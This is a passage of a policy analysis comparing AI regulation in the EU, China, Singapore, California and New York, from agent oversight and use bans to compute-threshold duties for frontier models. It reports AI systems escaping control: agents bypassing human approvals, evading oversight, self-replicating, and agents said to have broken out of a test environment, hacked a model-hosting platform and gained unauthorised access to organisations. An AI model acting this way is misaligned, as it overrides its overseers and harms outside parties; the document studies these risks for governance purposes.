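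The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the Act's existing definitions cover agents. An agent usually contains a general-purpose AI model, so the company that makes the model and the company that builds the agent around it can each have separate duties. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses systemic risk, a classification that brings extra duties. The Act does not make any level of autonomy illegal in itself.

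In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026), Kathrin Gardhouse and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it works badly in practice. They cite Article 14's stop button as one example, since an agent that has already placed orders or moved money may have no safe state to return to.

They also point out that the Act's accuracy requirement assumes there is a correct answer to compare with. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and there may be no single correct allocation. Another gap is that the Act names older attacks, such as tampering with training data, but not prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads.

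Gardhouse and Oueslati disagree with the Commission less than the article's title suggests. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Gardhouse and Oueslati mainly want technical standards that deal with agents explicitly, and guidance from the Commission's AI Office for companies that make the most powerful models. Neither would require rewriting the Act. More precise standards would not fix every problem, because some payments cannot be reversed.

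On 20 July 2026 the Commission published guidelines on Article 50, which requires certain AI systems to disclose that they are AI. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the guidelines are not binding but should influence how national authorities enforce the article. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* notes that they contain wording specifically about agents. Article 50 took effect on 2 August and covers what people must know about an AI system, but it does not settle which decisions the system may take alone. The AI Office has also invited bids for technical work on AI safety, including testing the safety and security of agents.

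### Booking a trip under three sets of rules

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a flight and hotel for a conference for no more than €900. The agent compares prices, enters the traveller's passport details and pays with a stored card. The best flight is non-refundable and nearly sold out. Some phones in China already do a simpler version of this. 周 and colleagues describe a Nubia phone, still in early trials, that chooses a taxi service, vehicle and route when a user asks aloud for a ride home.

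In China, the agent could probably compare fares by itself and pay under the user's authorisation. A package costing €950 would exceed that authorisation, even if it were better value. The right to a final say is harder to apply. After the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket, the user can overrule it only by losing the money, so a cautious company would ask the user to confirm before the agent pays. But the Opinions do not clearly require this, and someone could argue that the user had the final say when they set the budget.

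The Opinions promote uses such as tourism, online shopping and bill payment, so the company would probably assess its own agent. If the agent came preinstalled on a phone, the phone would have to pass the industry ministry's tests. The airline could declare that agents may not use its app. It is unclear who would pay if the agent booked the wrong date. Meng reports that some companies' terms describe the software as the user's agent in the legal sense, which would leave the user responsible for the mistake.

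IMDA's framework is for organisations, so suppose the traveller's employer in Singapore provides the agent. The employer would note that the agent handles passport data, deals with outside systems and can make irreversible purchases. It might let the agent buy train tickets for under €200 and require a manager's approval for anything more expensive or non-refundable. Ideally the company card would enforce the limit, so the agent could not overspend even if it misread its instructions. The employer would also monitor how often managers reject a booking and how long they take to decide, since a manager who approves every trip within three seconds is probably not checking them. The framework has no penalty for an employer that does none of this.

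In the EU, booking travel is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, so Article 14, which requires human oversight, does not apply. The traveller must be told that the agent is an AI, unless this is obvious. If the agent messages a hotel clerk, the clerk should be told as well. The Act's ban on manipulation requires significant harm, which an agent would be unlikely to cause by nudging the traveller towards a slightly overpriced hotel. The GDPR protects the passport data, and ordinary consumer and payment law still applies. The AI Act itself would let the agent spend the whole €900 without asking anyone, and the same would be true of €9,000.

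### Permission and ability

An agent with limited authority can reasonably be called a tool, because a person sets its goal, keeps the most important decisions and can withdraw its permissions. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think stories about runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can impose computing quotas, credit limits, access controls and shutdowns. Aguirre similarly says a controllable system requires human decisions and guaranteed limits.

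This argument is convincing for narrow agents. A program that can only search for fares and spend up to €200 cannot do much harm, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. The argument is less convincing for a highly capable general agent, because a limit on authority leaves its abilities unchanged. An accountant who may not approve payments above €10,000 still knows how to make one. And the agent's owner can raise the limit by changing a setting. Aguirre also counts systems that someone could easily make autonomous, so a spending limit alone would not take a powerful general agent out of the triple intersection.

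The limits may also fail while they are in force. Meng gives the example of an office agent told to improve efficiency, which might bypass human approvals because they slow the work down. Nannini and colleagues see a particular risk that agents may learn to evade oversight through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful results. Controls outside the model help, but more capable agents need better controls.

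So limiting an agent's authority can make a particular use of it tool-like. To make the system itself a tool in Aguirre's sense, its makers would have to guarantee that the limits hold and that nobody can easily remove them. The rules in China, Singapore and the EU do not require this guarantee. Companies may well loosen the limits as their confidence grows. Dayos, for instance, plans to reconsider whether its agent should handle some of the riskiest requests once better safeguards are proven.

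## Bans on particular uses of AI

A tool-only program needs governments to ban some AI altogether, as well as to set conditions such as oversight duties and spending limits on the AI they allow. Several governments already have such bans. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits ten practices, including social scoring and software that undresses people in photographs. China bars companies from offering virtual partners to children, and Illinois bars them from offering AI therapy. These bans depend mostly on what a system is for, whom it affects and where it is used, and very little on how powerful it is.

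### The ten practices in Article 5

Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The 2026 Digital Omnibus added two more, both on sexual material. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives 2 December 2026 as the date they start to apply. The table summarises the original eight from the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu and the new ones from the Official Journal of the European Union.

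| AI that... | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|
| manipulates or deceives people | Applies only if the AI seriously distorts their decisions and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| exploits age, disability or social or economic hardship | Also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm |
| scores people on their behaviour or personality over time | Applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour |
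| predicts who will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality; AI may support a human assessment based on verifiable facts |
| scrapes faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV for a recognition database | Searches for particular people remain legal |
| infers emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are exempt |
| sorts individuals by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets is exempt |
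| identifies people in public places in real time for the police | Police may look for certain victims, missing people and suspects in serious crimes, or try to prevent specific grave threats |
| makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent | Suppliers are liable if this is the system's purpose, or a foreseeable result that they have not adequately guarded against |
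| makes child sexual abuse material | The same test applies to suppliers; authorised police work and safety testing are exempt |

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that a ban applies only when all its conditions are met at once. Several of the bans are therefore narrower than they sound. The ban on predicting crime, for example, does not cover software that forecasts which streets will have burglaries or which companies will commit tax fraud. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic analysis, also describes the restrictive scope of Article 5 as limited.

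The rule on live facial recognition is closer to a licence than a ban. A member state must first pass a law allowing its police to use the exceptions. A court or independent authority must then approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can start at once, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete everything they collected.

A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than double the maximum for breaking the oversight rules. According to Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*, the actual fine depends on the case.

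### Anger in a call centre

The Commission published guidelines on the original eight bans on 4 February 2025. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The guidelines contain dozens of examples, and those on emotion recognition best show how the bans work.

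According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a call centre with software that detects anger in people's voices may not use it to track its employees' emotions. It may use the software on customers, for example to help staff cope with angry callers.

Other uses of similar software would come out like this:

- A trainee practises with the software, and the results never reach the personnel department or affect the trainee's job. This is legal.
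- The employer wants to find staff who are close to burnout. This is illegal, even though it sounds medical, because the Commission reads the medical exception narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and general monitoring of stress or wellbeing does not qualify.
- A chemical plant monitors workers for stress or lost concentration while they handle dangerous substances. This can be legal, but the plant may not use the data to judge their performance.
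- A shop watches its cashiers' faces for signs that they are about to steal. This is illegal, because "safety" means protecting life and health, and property does not count.
- A haulage company detects when its drivers are tired. The ban does not apply at all, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state and not as an emotion.

The Act treats uses that qualify for the medical or safety exception as high-risk, so Article 14's oversight duty will generally apply to them.

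The developer of a general-purpose system that can recognise emotions often cannot know where its customers will use it. The Commission suggests that the developer prohibit illegal uses in its terms and explain them in its instructions. If the developer learns that a customer is breaking the rule, it should act. The employer is responsible whatever the contract says.

The reasons for this ban also differ greatly from Aguirre's. Aguirre wants to forbid systems because they would work too well, while lawmakers were worried partly because emotion recognition works badly. The Act's preamble cites serious doubts about the technology's scientific basis, as well as the unequal power between employers and workers, or between schools and students.

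### When a missing safeguard makes a product illegal

The two new bans go further into a product's design. They followed a scandal and a campaign by 57 members of the European Parliament, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). It is now illegal in the EU to sell or use a "nudifier" app, which is built to undress people in photographs, but an ordinary image generator may do the same thing on request.

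The law therefore has a second test for suppliers, based on whether the system's design, training, capabilities or features make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes by the user. If they do, the supplier needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the images, and must correct misuse that people report. The preamble lists measures such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. These measures count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

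Whether a user breaks the ban depends only on what they use the system for. Someone who makes holiday pictures with a badly protected image generator breaks no rule, even if its supplier does. But using a well-protected generator to make a fake nude of a classmate, after defeating its safeguards, is a forbidden purpose.

This is the part of Article 5 that most resembles a tool-only law. A general image generator that lacks safeguards cannot lawfully go on sale, even if its maker intends it for advertising or art. The maker has to control what the system can do before releasing it. But no official has to approve the safeguards first, and according to the preamble, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities". Aguirre proposes intervening during development for the most powerful systems.

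### Little sign of enforcement

The Article 5 bans started in February 2025, but the Act's penalty rules only began to apply that August. The penalties for the two new bans are only days old, and the top tier of fines covers those bans too (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) described events at AI laboratories as the rules' first test. This suggests that the bans in Article 5 had not produced a major case in their first 20 months. The bans may still have had an effect, because there is no case to bring when a company drops a product to avoid a fine. But there would also be few cases if few companies had been selling the banned products anyway, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

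The Omnibus may make enforcement against the largest companies easier. It gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The office can investigate these systems, inspect premises and impose fines. A complaint about a big company's chatbot would usually go to one specialised regulator instead of 27 national ones.

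### China's rules for artificial companions

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic Interactive AI Services, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services for the Chinese public that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Typical examples are virtual girlfriends and companions for lonely pensioners. The Measures exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research if they involve no continuing emotional interaction.

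The clearest ban in China's rules on humanlike AI services is on virtual partners and virtual family members for anyone under 18 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). For other humanlike services, children under 14 need a guardian's consent. Providers must identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and parental controls.

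The Measures also restrict how providers treat adults. A provider may not flatter users excessively, make them emotionally dependent, damage their real relationships, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. It may not design a service to replace real social contact. If a user seems addicted, the provider must remind them that they are talking to an AI and, after every two consecutive hours of use, show how long they have been using it. If a user threatens suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The provider must also let users leave easily, so it can't have a virtual companion plead with them to stay.

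Before launching such a service, the company must assess its safety and send a report to the provincial internet regulator. It must do so again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Before listing the app, app stores must check that the company has done this. The fines are very small by European standards, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also order a company to stop the service.

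These rules probably explain why ByteDance and Alibaba shut down the customised agents in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. Users choose a customised agent's personality, so they can easily come to treat it as a friend or lover. A chatbot that answers questions and helps with work is exempt, but one that hosts thousands of such characters may not be. If it isn't, the company would have to check ages, watch for dependence and assess the safety of characters that its users had largely designed. Removing the feature is much cheaper, and the company can keep running the rest of the chatbot as an assistant.

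Legal uncertainty may have added to the cost. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the Measures for defining concepts loosely and leaving it unclear which companies they regulate. It proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers. It also objects that the Measures identify vulnerable people by age alone, and proposes considering mental state as well. For example, a 30-year-old with depression may need more protection from an AI romantic partner than a 70-year-old in good mental health.

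The Measures discourage AI from becoming a companion, which can make them look like a tool-only law. The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, introduce them by asking what regulators fear when AI is no longer only a tool and starts to keep people company. But a virtual girlfriend can be a weak system that cannot act in the world, while an AI with no personality that does brilliant research would fall under the exemption for scientific research.

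The Chinese government does not want to eliminate AI companions either. 董 and 汪 point out that the State Council's 2025 "AI+" plan calls for faster development of companion applications. Jiang (2026) reports in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that an official of the internet regulator similarly presented the Measures as a way to promote healthy development.

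### Therapists and friends in American states

Illinois bans AI from acting as a therapist. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. The AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, conduct therapy with the client or detect the client's emotions, and a professional must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

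The Act has no procedure for approving an AI therapist based on evidence that it works, so even a chatbot that outperformed every psychologist in Illinois in clinical trials would remain illegal as a therapist. This is stricter than Aguirre's licensing scheme and the opposite of Utah's prescribing pilots, which give an AI more independence if its results are good. However, whether the ban applies depends heavily on how a company presents its product. Self-help material that does not claim to be therapy is exempt, so a company might legally offer much the same conversations if it calls its product a "wellness" app.

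California regulates companion chatbots but does not ban them. Its Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots and most video game characters. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is an AI. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

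If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Assembly Bill 489, another California law that took effect on the same day, forbids AI products to imply that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares an earlier draft of China's Measures with the laws on AI companions in New York and California. 辛 argues that the American laws treat AI as a value-neutral tool, let users decide what kind of relationship they want, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and is meant to build social values into the product. This description of the American laws fits California fairly well, although its rules for minors go beyond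 extreme cases. It doesn't fit Illinois, where clients can't choose an AI therapist even if they would prefer one.

Governments are adopting one another's concerns more than their methods. In *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, Duball describes the Chinese Measures as part of a worldwide increase in rules on chatbots that can harm the people who confide in them.

### Whether these bans set a precedent

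Supporters of tool-only AI could take some encouragement from these laws, which show that governments will sometimes forbid a technology that companies want to sell, despite the common objection that they never will. The EU backs its bans with fines that would hurt even the largest companies. Illinois closed a market to AI no matter how good the products might become. The new rule on image generators also shows that lawmakers can ban a system based on its capabilities and safeguards, even if its maker had no bad intentions.

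These bans are a weaker precedent for banning superintelligence than they seem, because few voters will miss most of the banned products, such as nudifier apps and AI romantic companions for children. Lawmakers made exceptions for applications that seemed more valuable, as the EU did for police facial recognition. Superintelligence, if it worked, might be the most valuable product ever made, so a ban on it would face far more pressure for exceptions.

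These measures also differ from a tool-only program in timing. The ban on sexual deepfakes followed a scandal with real victims, and the rules on companions address harms that users were already suffering. A tool-only program would have governments act before a disaster. The EU wrote some of its original bans partly as a precaution, so governments can act early, but none of those bans required a company to abandon its main line of research.

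The EU bans also differ from tool-AI principles in purpose. They protect privacy, dignity and equal treatment, and some overlap with older laws. For example, the Commission considers indiscriminate scraping of faces for recognition databases already illegal under data protection law. Tool-AI principles aim to keep AI a tool, but the Bundesnetzagentur, in explaining the bans on manipulation and exploitation, warns that AI might reduce people to "mere tools" for someone else's ends.

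A company that trained a superintelligence in California and used it only for its own AI research would fall outside these bans. The Illinois and California laws would not apply because the system offers no therapy or companionship, and China's Measures would not apply because the Chinese public has no access to it. Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers supplying or using AI in the EU, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before release. The Commission's guidelines even allow developers to experiment at this stage with techniques that would count as illegal manipulation in a consumer product. The Act also excludes military and national security uses.

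If the company later sold access in Europe, the ban on manipulation might matter. The Commission expects providers not to release general-purpose systems that are reasonably likely to manipulate people in harmful ways. A regulator could argue that nobody can rule out such manipulation by a system far more persuasive than any human, so the system must stay off the market. This is probably the best argument for reading Article 5 as a ban on superintelligence. But the regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely, whereas under a tool-only program the company would have to show that its system was safe. The question would also arise only after the company had built the system.

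## Legal duties triggered by a model's generality, capability or computing power

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that regulates powerful AI models, whatever people use them for. All three laws rely on a count of the computation used in training, which is also the starting point of Aguirre's program, and all three treat a model's escape from human control as a risk. A developer whose model exceeds the computation threshold must assess the dangers, write down how it will manage them and report serious incidents, but the laws don't limit the size of the models it may build.

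### How a model qualifies for the EU's duties

Chapter V of the EU AI Act has two levels. The first covers every general-purpose AI model, defined in the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce text, speech, images or video. Nannini and colleagues point out that even a model at the frontier of the field could be too narrow to meet the definition. Chapter V might therefore impose no duties on the provider of a successor to AlphaFold, however much computation the model took.

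Providers at this level have mostly administrative duties. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The second level is for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the abilities of the most powerful models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can get there in three ways:

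- Tests and benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities".
- Its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, in which case the Act presumes that it has such capabilities.
- The Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists, because the model has an equivalent impact or equivalent capabilities.

DATUREX's *Annex XIII* lists what the European Commission must consider before it designates a model, beginning with the number of parameters, the training data and the computation. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

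All three of Aguirre's properties therefore appear in EU law. Generality determines whether Chapter V covers a model, and capability, or computation as a proxy for it, determines whether the extra duties apply. Autonomy matters mainly when the Commission is considering a model below 10²⁵ FLOP that works unusually well as an agent, because models above that threshold get the extra duties even if they can only answer questions. The Act has no separate category for models that are strong in all three properties.

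The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, while Aguirre compares systems with human experts. If the most advanced models all became superhuman, a human-level model might no longer have high-impact capabilities, although it could still be presumed to have them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 51, the Commission must change this threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can also argue that the model is harmless.

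### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four more duties. It must evaluate the model, partly by having testers attack it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including any that arise during development. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders.

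These duties are broad, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies the detail. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Most leading Western developers have signed, but Meta has not (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*).

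The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to examine four risks in every systemic-risk model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and autonomous work on improving AI. Aguirre expects the last of these to lead to superintelligence.

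A signatory first writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers and states which tiers are acceptable. It might decide that a model able to copy itself to an outside server and keep running there is in the unacceptable tier. The signatory then tests the model and, if the model shows that ability, must either add safeguards and test again or withhold it. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. The Code's examples of safeguards include techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, which is close to what Aguirre demands, but signatories don't have to use them.

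This is the closest EU law comes to a rule that a dangerous system must wait until someone has shown it to be safe. But the company decides where the unacceptable tier begins, runs most of the tests and judges the results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers have partly written the definitions the AI Office is enforcing, and that they need not disclose choices such as when they stopped testing. Lena proposes a public list of these choices, which would leave companies free to make them as they like.

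Several civil society groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026, together with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. They argued that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute).

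### The power to recall a model

Chapter V's duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can appoint independent experts for an evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

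Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission its strongest power over general-purpose AI models. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal keeps a model from reaching new customers, while a recall aims to get it back from existing ones. A recall would be simple for a model that customers use over the internet, because the company can switch off access, but nearly impossible for a model whose weights anyone can download.

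The Commission can fine a provider that refuses its request. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Most disputes would probably end this way, because both sides avoid going to court.

The Commission has not yet ordered any company to restrict or recall a model. It started with questions:

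- On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The requests dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports.
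- On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this the first time that the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.
- In October, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents, which the office judged insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.
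- In November, the Commission asked both companies for more, including information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

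Euronews presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Some lawyers say it does not, because of the exemption for research and testing. The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale. Stanciuc mentions a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

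The European Commission's argument is fairly good for a model that later goes on sale, because the provider then has to answer for how it developed the model, but much weaker for a model that is never released. The Commission's *General FAQ* partly addresses this weakness. Internal use can count as putting a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that runs a company's customer service would probably qualify, but one that only does AI research might not.

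### Where the general-purpose rules came from

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI and had no chapter on models. Bertuzzi attributes the later addition of one to ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022. ChatGPT made the subject urgent, but the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Aguirre heads, had already asked the Commission in 2021 to address the growing generality of AI systems. Drafts by EU governments began to mention general-purpose AI that November, a year before ChatGPT's launch. This timing is consistent with the institute having had some influence, but other groups were asking for similar things.

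The best evidence of what the drafters thought of the institute is a letter from April 2023, signed by twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two who led Parliament's work on the Act. They were replying to the institute's recent open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The members shared some of the institute's concerns but considered parts of its letter alarmist. They promised rules for very powerful AI within the Act but did not take up the call for a pause.

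Some of the institute's harshest critics also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, had criticized the pause letter for dwelling on hypothetical dangers while companies were already harming people. In the same month, she signed an AI Now Institute policy brief that opposed leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act, citing biased data, privacy and the power of large companies. Chapter V's existence is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers had accepted tool-only thinking, but its treatment of loss of control is better evidence that they took one of the fears behind it seriously.

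The two groups still disagree about how to enforce the chapter. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that the Commission must not spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, and should ask whether companies have considered fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, hoped that the AI Office would not "waste their energy on niche concerns". By contrast, the letter that Uuk describes asks the Commission to follow up its questions about this year's incidents with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

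### California makes companies keep their own promises

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The cancelled federal order of 2023 used the same threshold. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

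These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few causes, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. When a company releases a new model, it must also publish a report on it that includes a summary of the company's risk assessments.

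The framework must address the risks of models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that such a model gets around oversight. The company must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks. These duties on internal use go further than what EU law clearly requires.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The fairly short list of incidents includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception that a model uses to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hacking a company like Hugging Face would probably not meet the first test, since nobody was hurt, but it might meet the second, depending on how the agents got out.

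The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. A company that has promised not to release a model with certain abilities can therefore be penalized for releasing it. But it can rewrite the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

California had come closer to a tool-only law in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down completely. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

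### New York drops its ban on unsafe releases

New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025 in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition.

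Even the original clause was weaker than a licensing requirement. A developer would not have needed approval to release a model, and the state would have had to prove in court that a release was unreasonable. Still, a court could have ruled that a company should not have released a model, regardless of the company's own framework, whereas the amended Act leaves the release decision to the developer.

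The remaining provisions closely follow California's law. The Act uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million of revenue, and it requires a published framework. It is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

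### Federal attempts to override the states

Under the American constitution, a federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July, and a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December.

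President Donald Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could also lose some broadband funding under the order. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers must still obey the state laws unless Congress or a court overrides them. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pass a law barring states from regulating AI development. Such a law would directly threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both regulate developers.

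This plan now has little time left, because any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses when the new Congress begins. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Some Democrats might accept pre-emption in return for strong federal rules, but then the states' duties would probably survive in some form.

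### A model trained with 5×10²⁷ FLOP

Suppose an American company with $20 billion of annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with 5×10²⁷ FLOP and wants to sell it in all three places. It has 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. The whole cluster then performs 2×10²⁰ FLOP per second, so training takes 2.5×10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. The run passes every threshold on the way:

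| Computation so far | Time since the start | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 8 minutes | Probably a general-purpose model in the EU |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 14 hours | Systemic-risk duties in the EU; reporting under Aguirre's program |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 days | Frontier model in California and New York |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 58 days | Aguirre's cap |
| 5×10²⁷ FLOP | 290 days | Training ends |

In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. It knows this from its plans, so it should probably do so before or soon after training begins. It must then carry out the four duties in Article 55. If it has signed the Code, it must also judge the risks acceptable by its own criteria before going ahead. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $600 million.

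California requires a published framework, a report when the model is released, summaries of the risks from internal use, and incident reports. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which this company earns in about 26 minutes. New York will require much the same documents starting in January 2027, with faster incident reports.

The developer doesn't need official approval in any of these places to train or release the model. The Commission could have the model withdrawn afterwards if it found a serious enough risk, but these laws give California and New York no comparable power. Training this model takes 500 times the computation of the EU's threshold and 50 times that of the American thresholds, but its developer has the same duties as one whose model only just crosses them.

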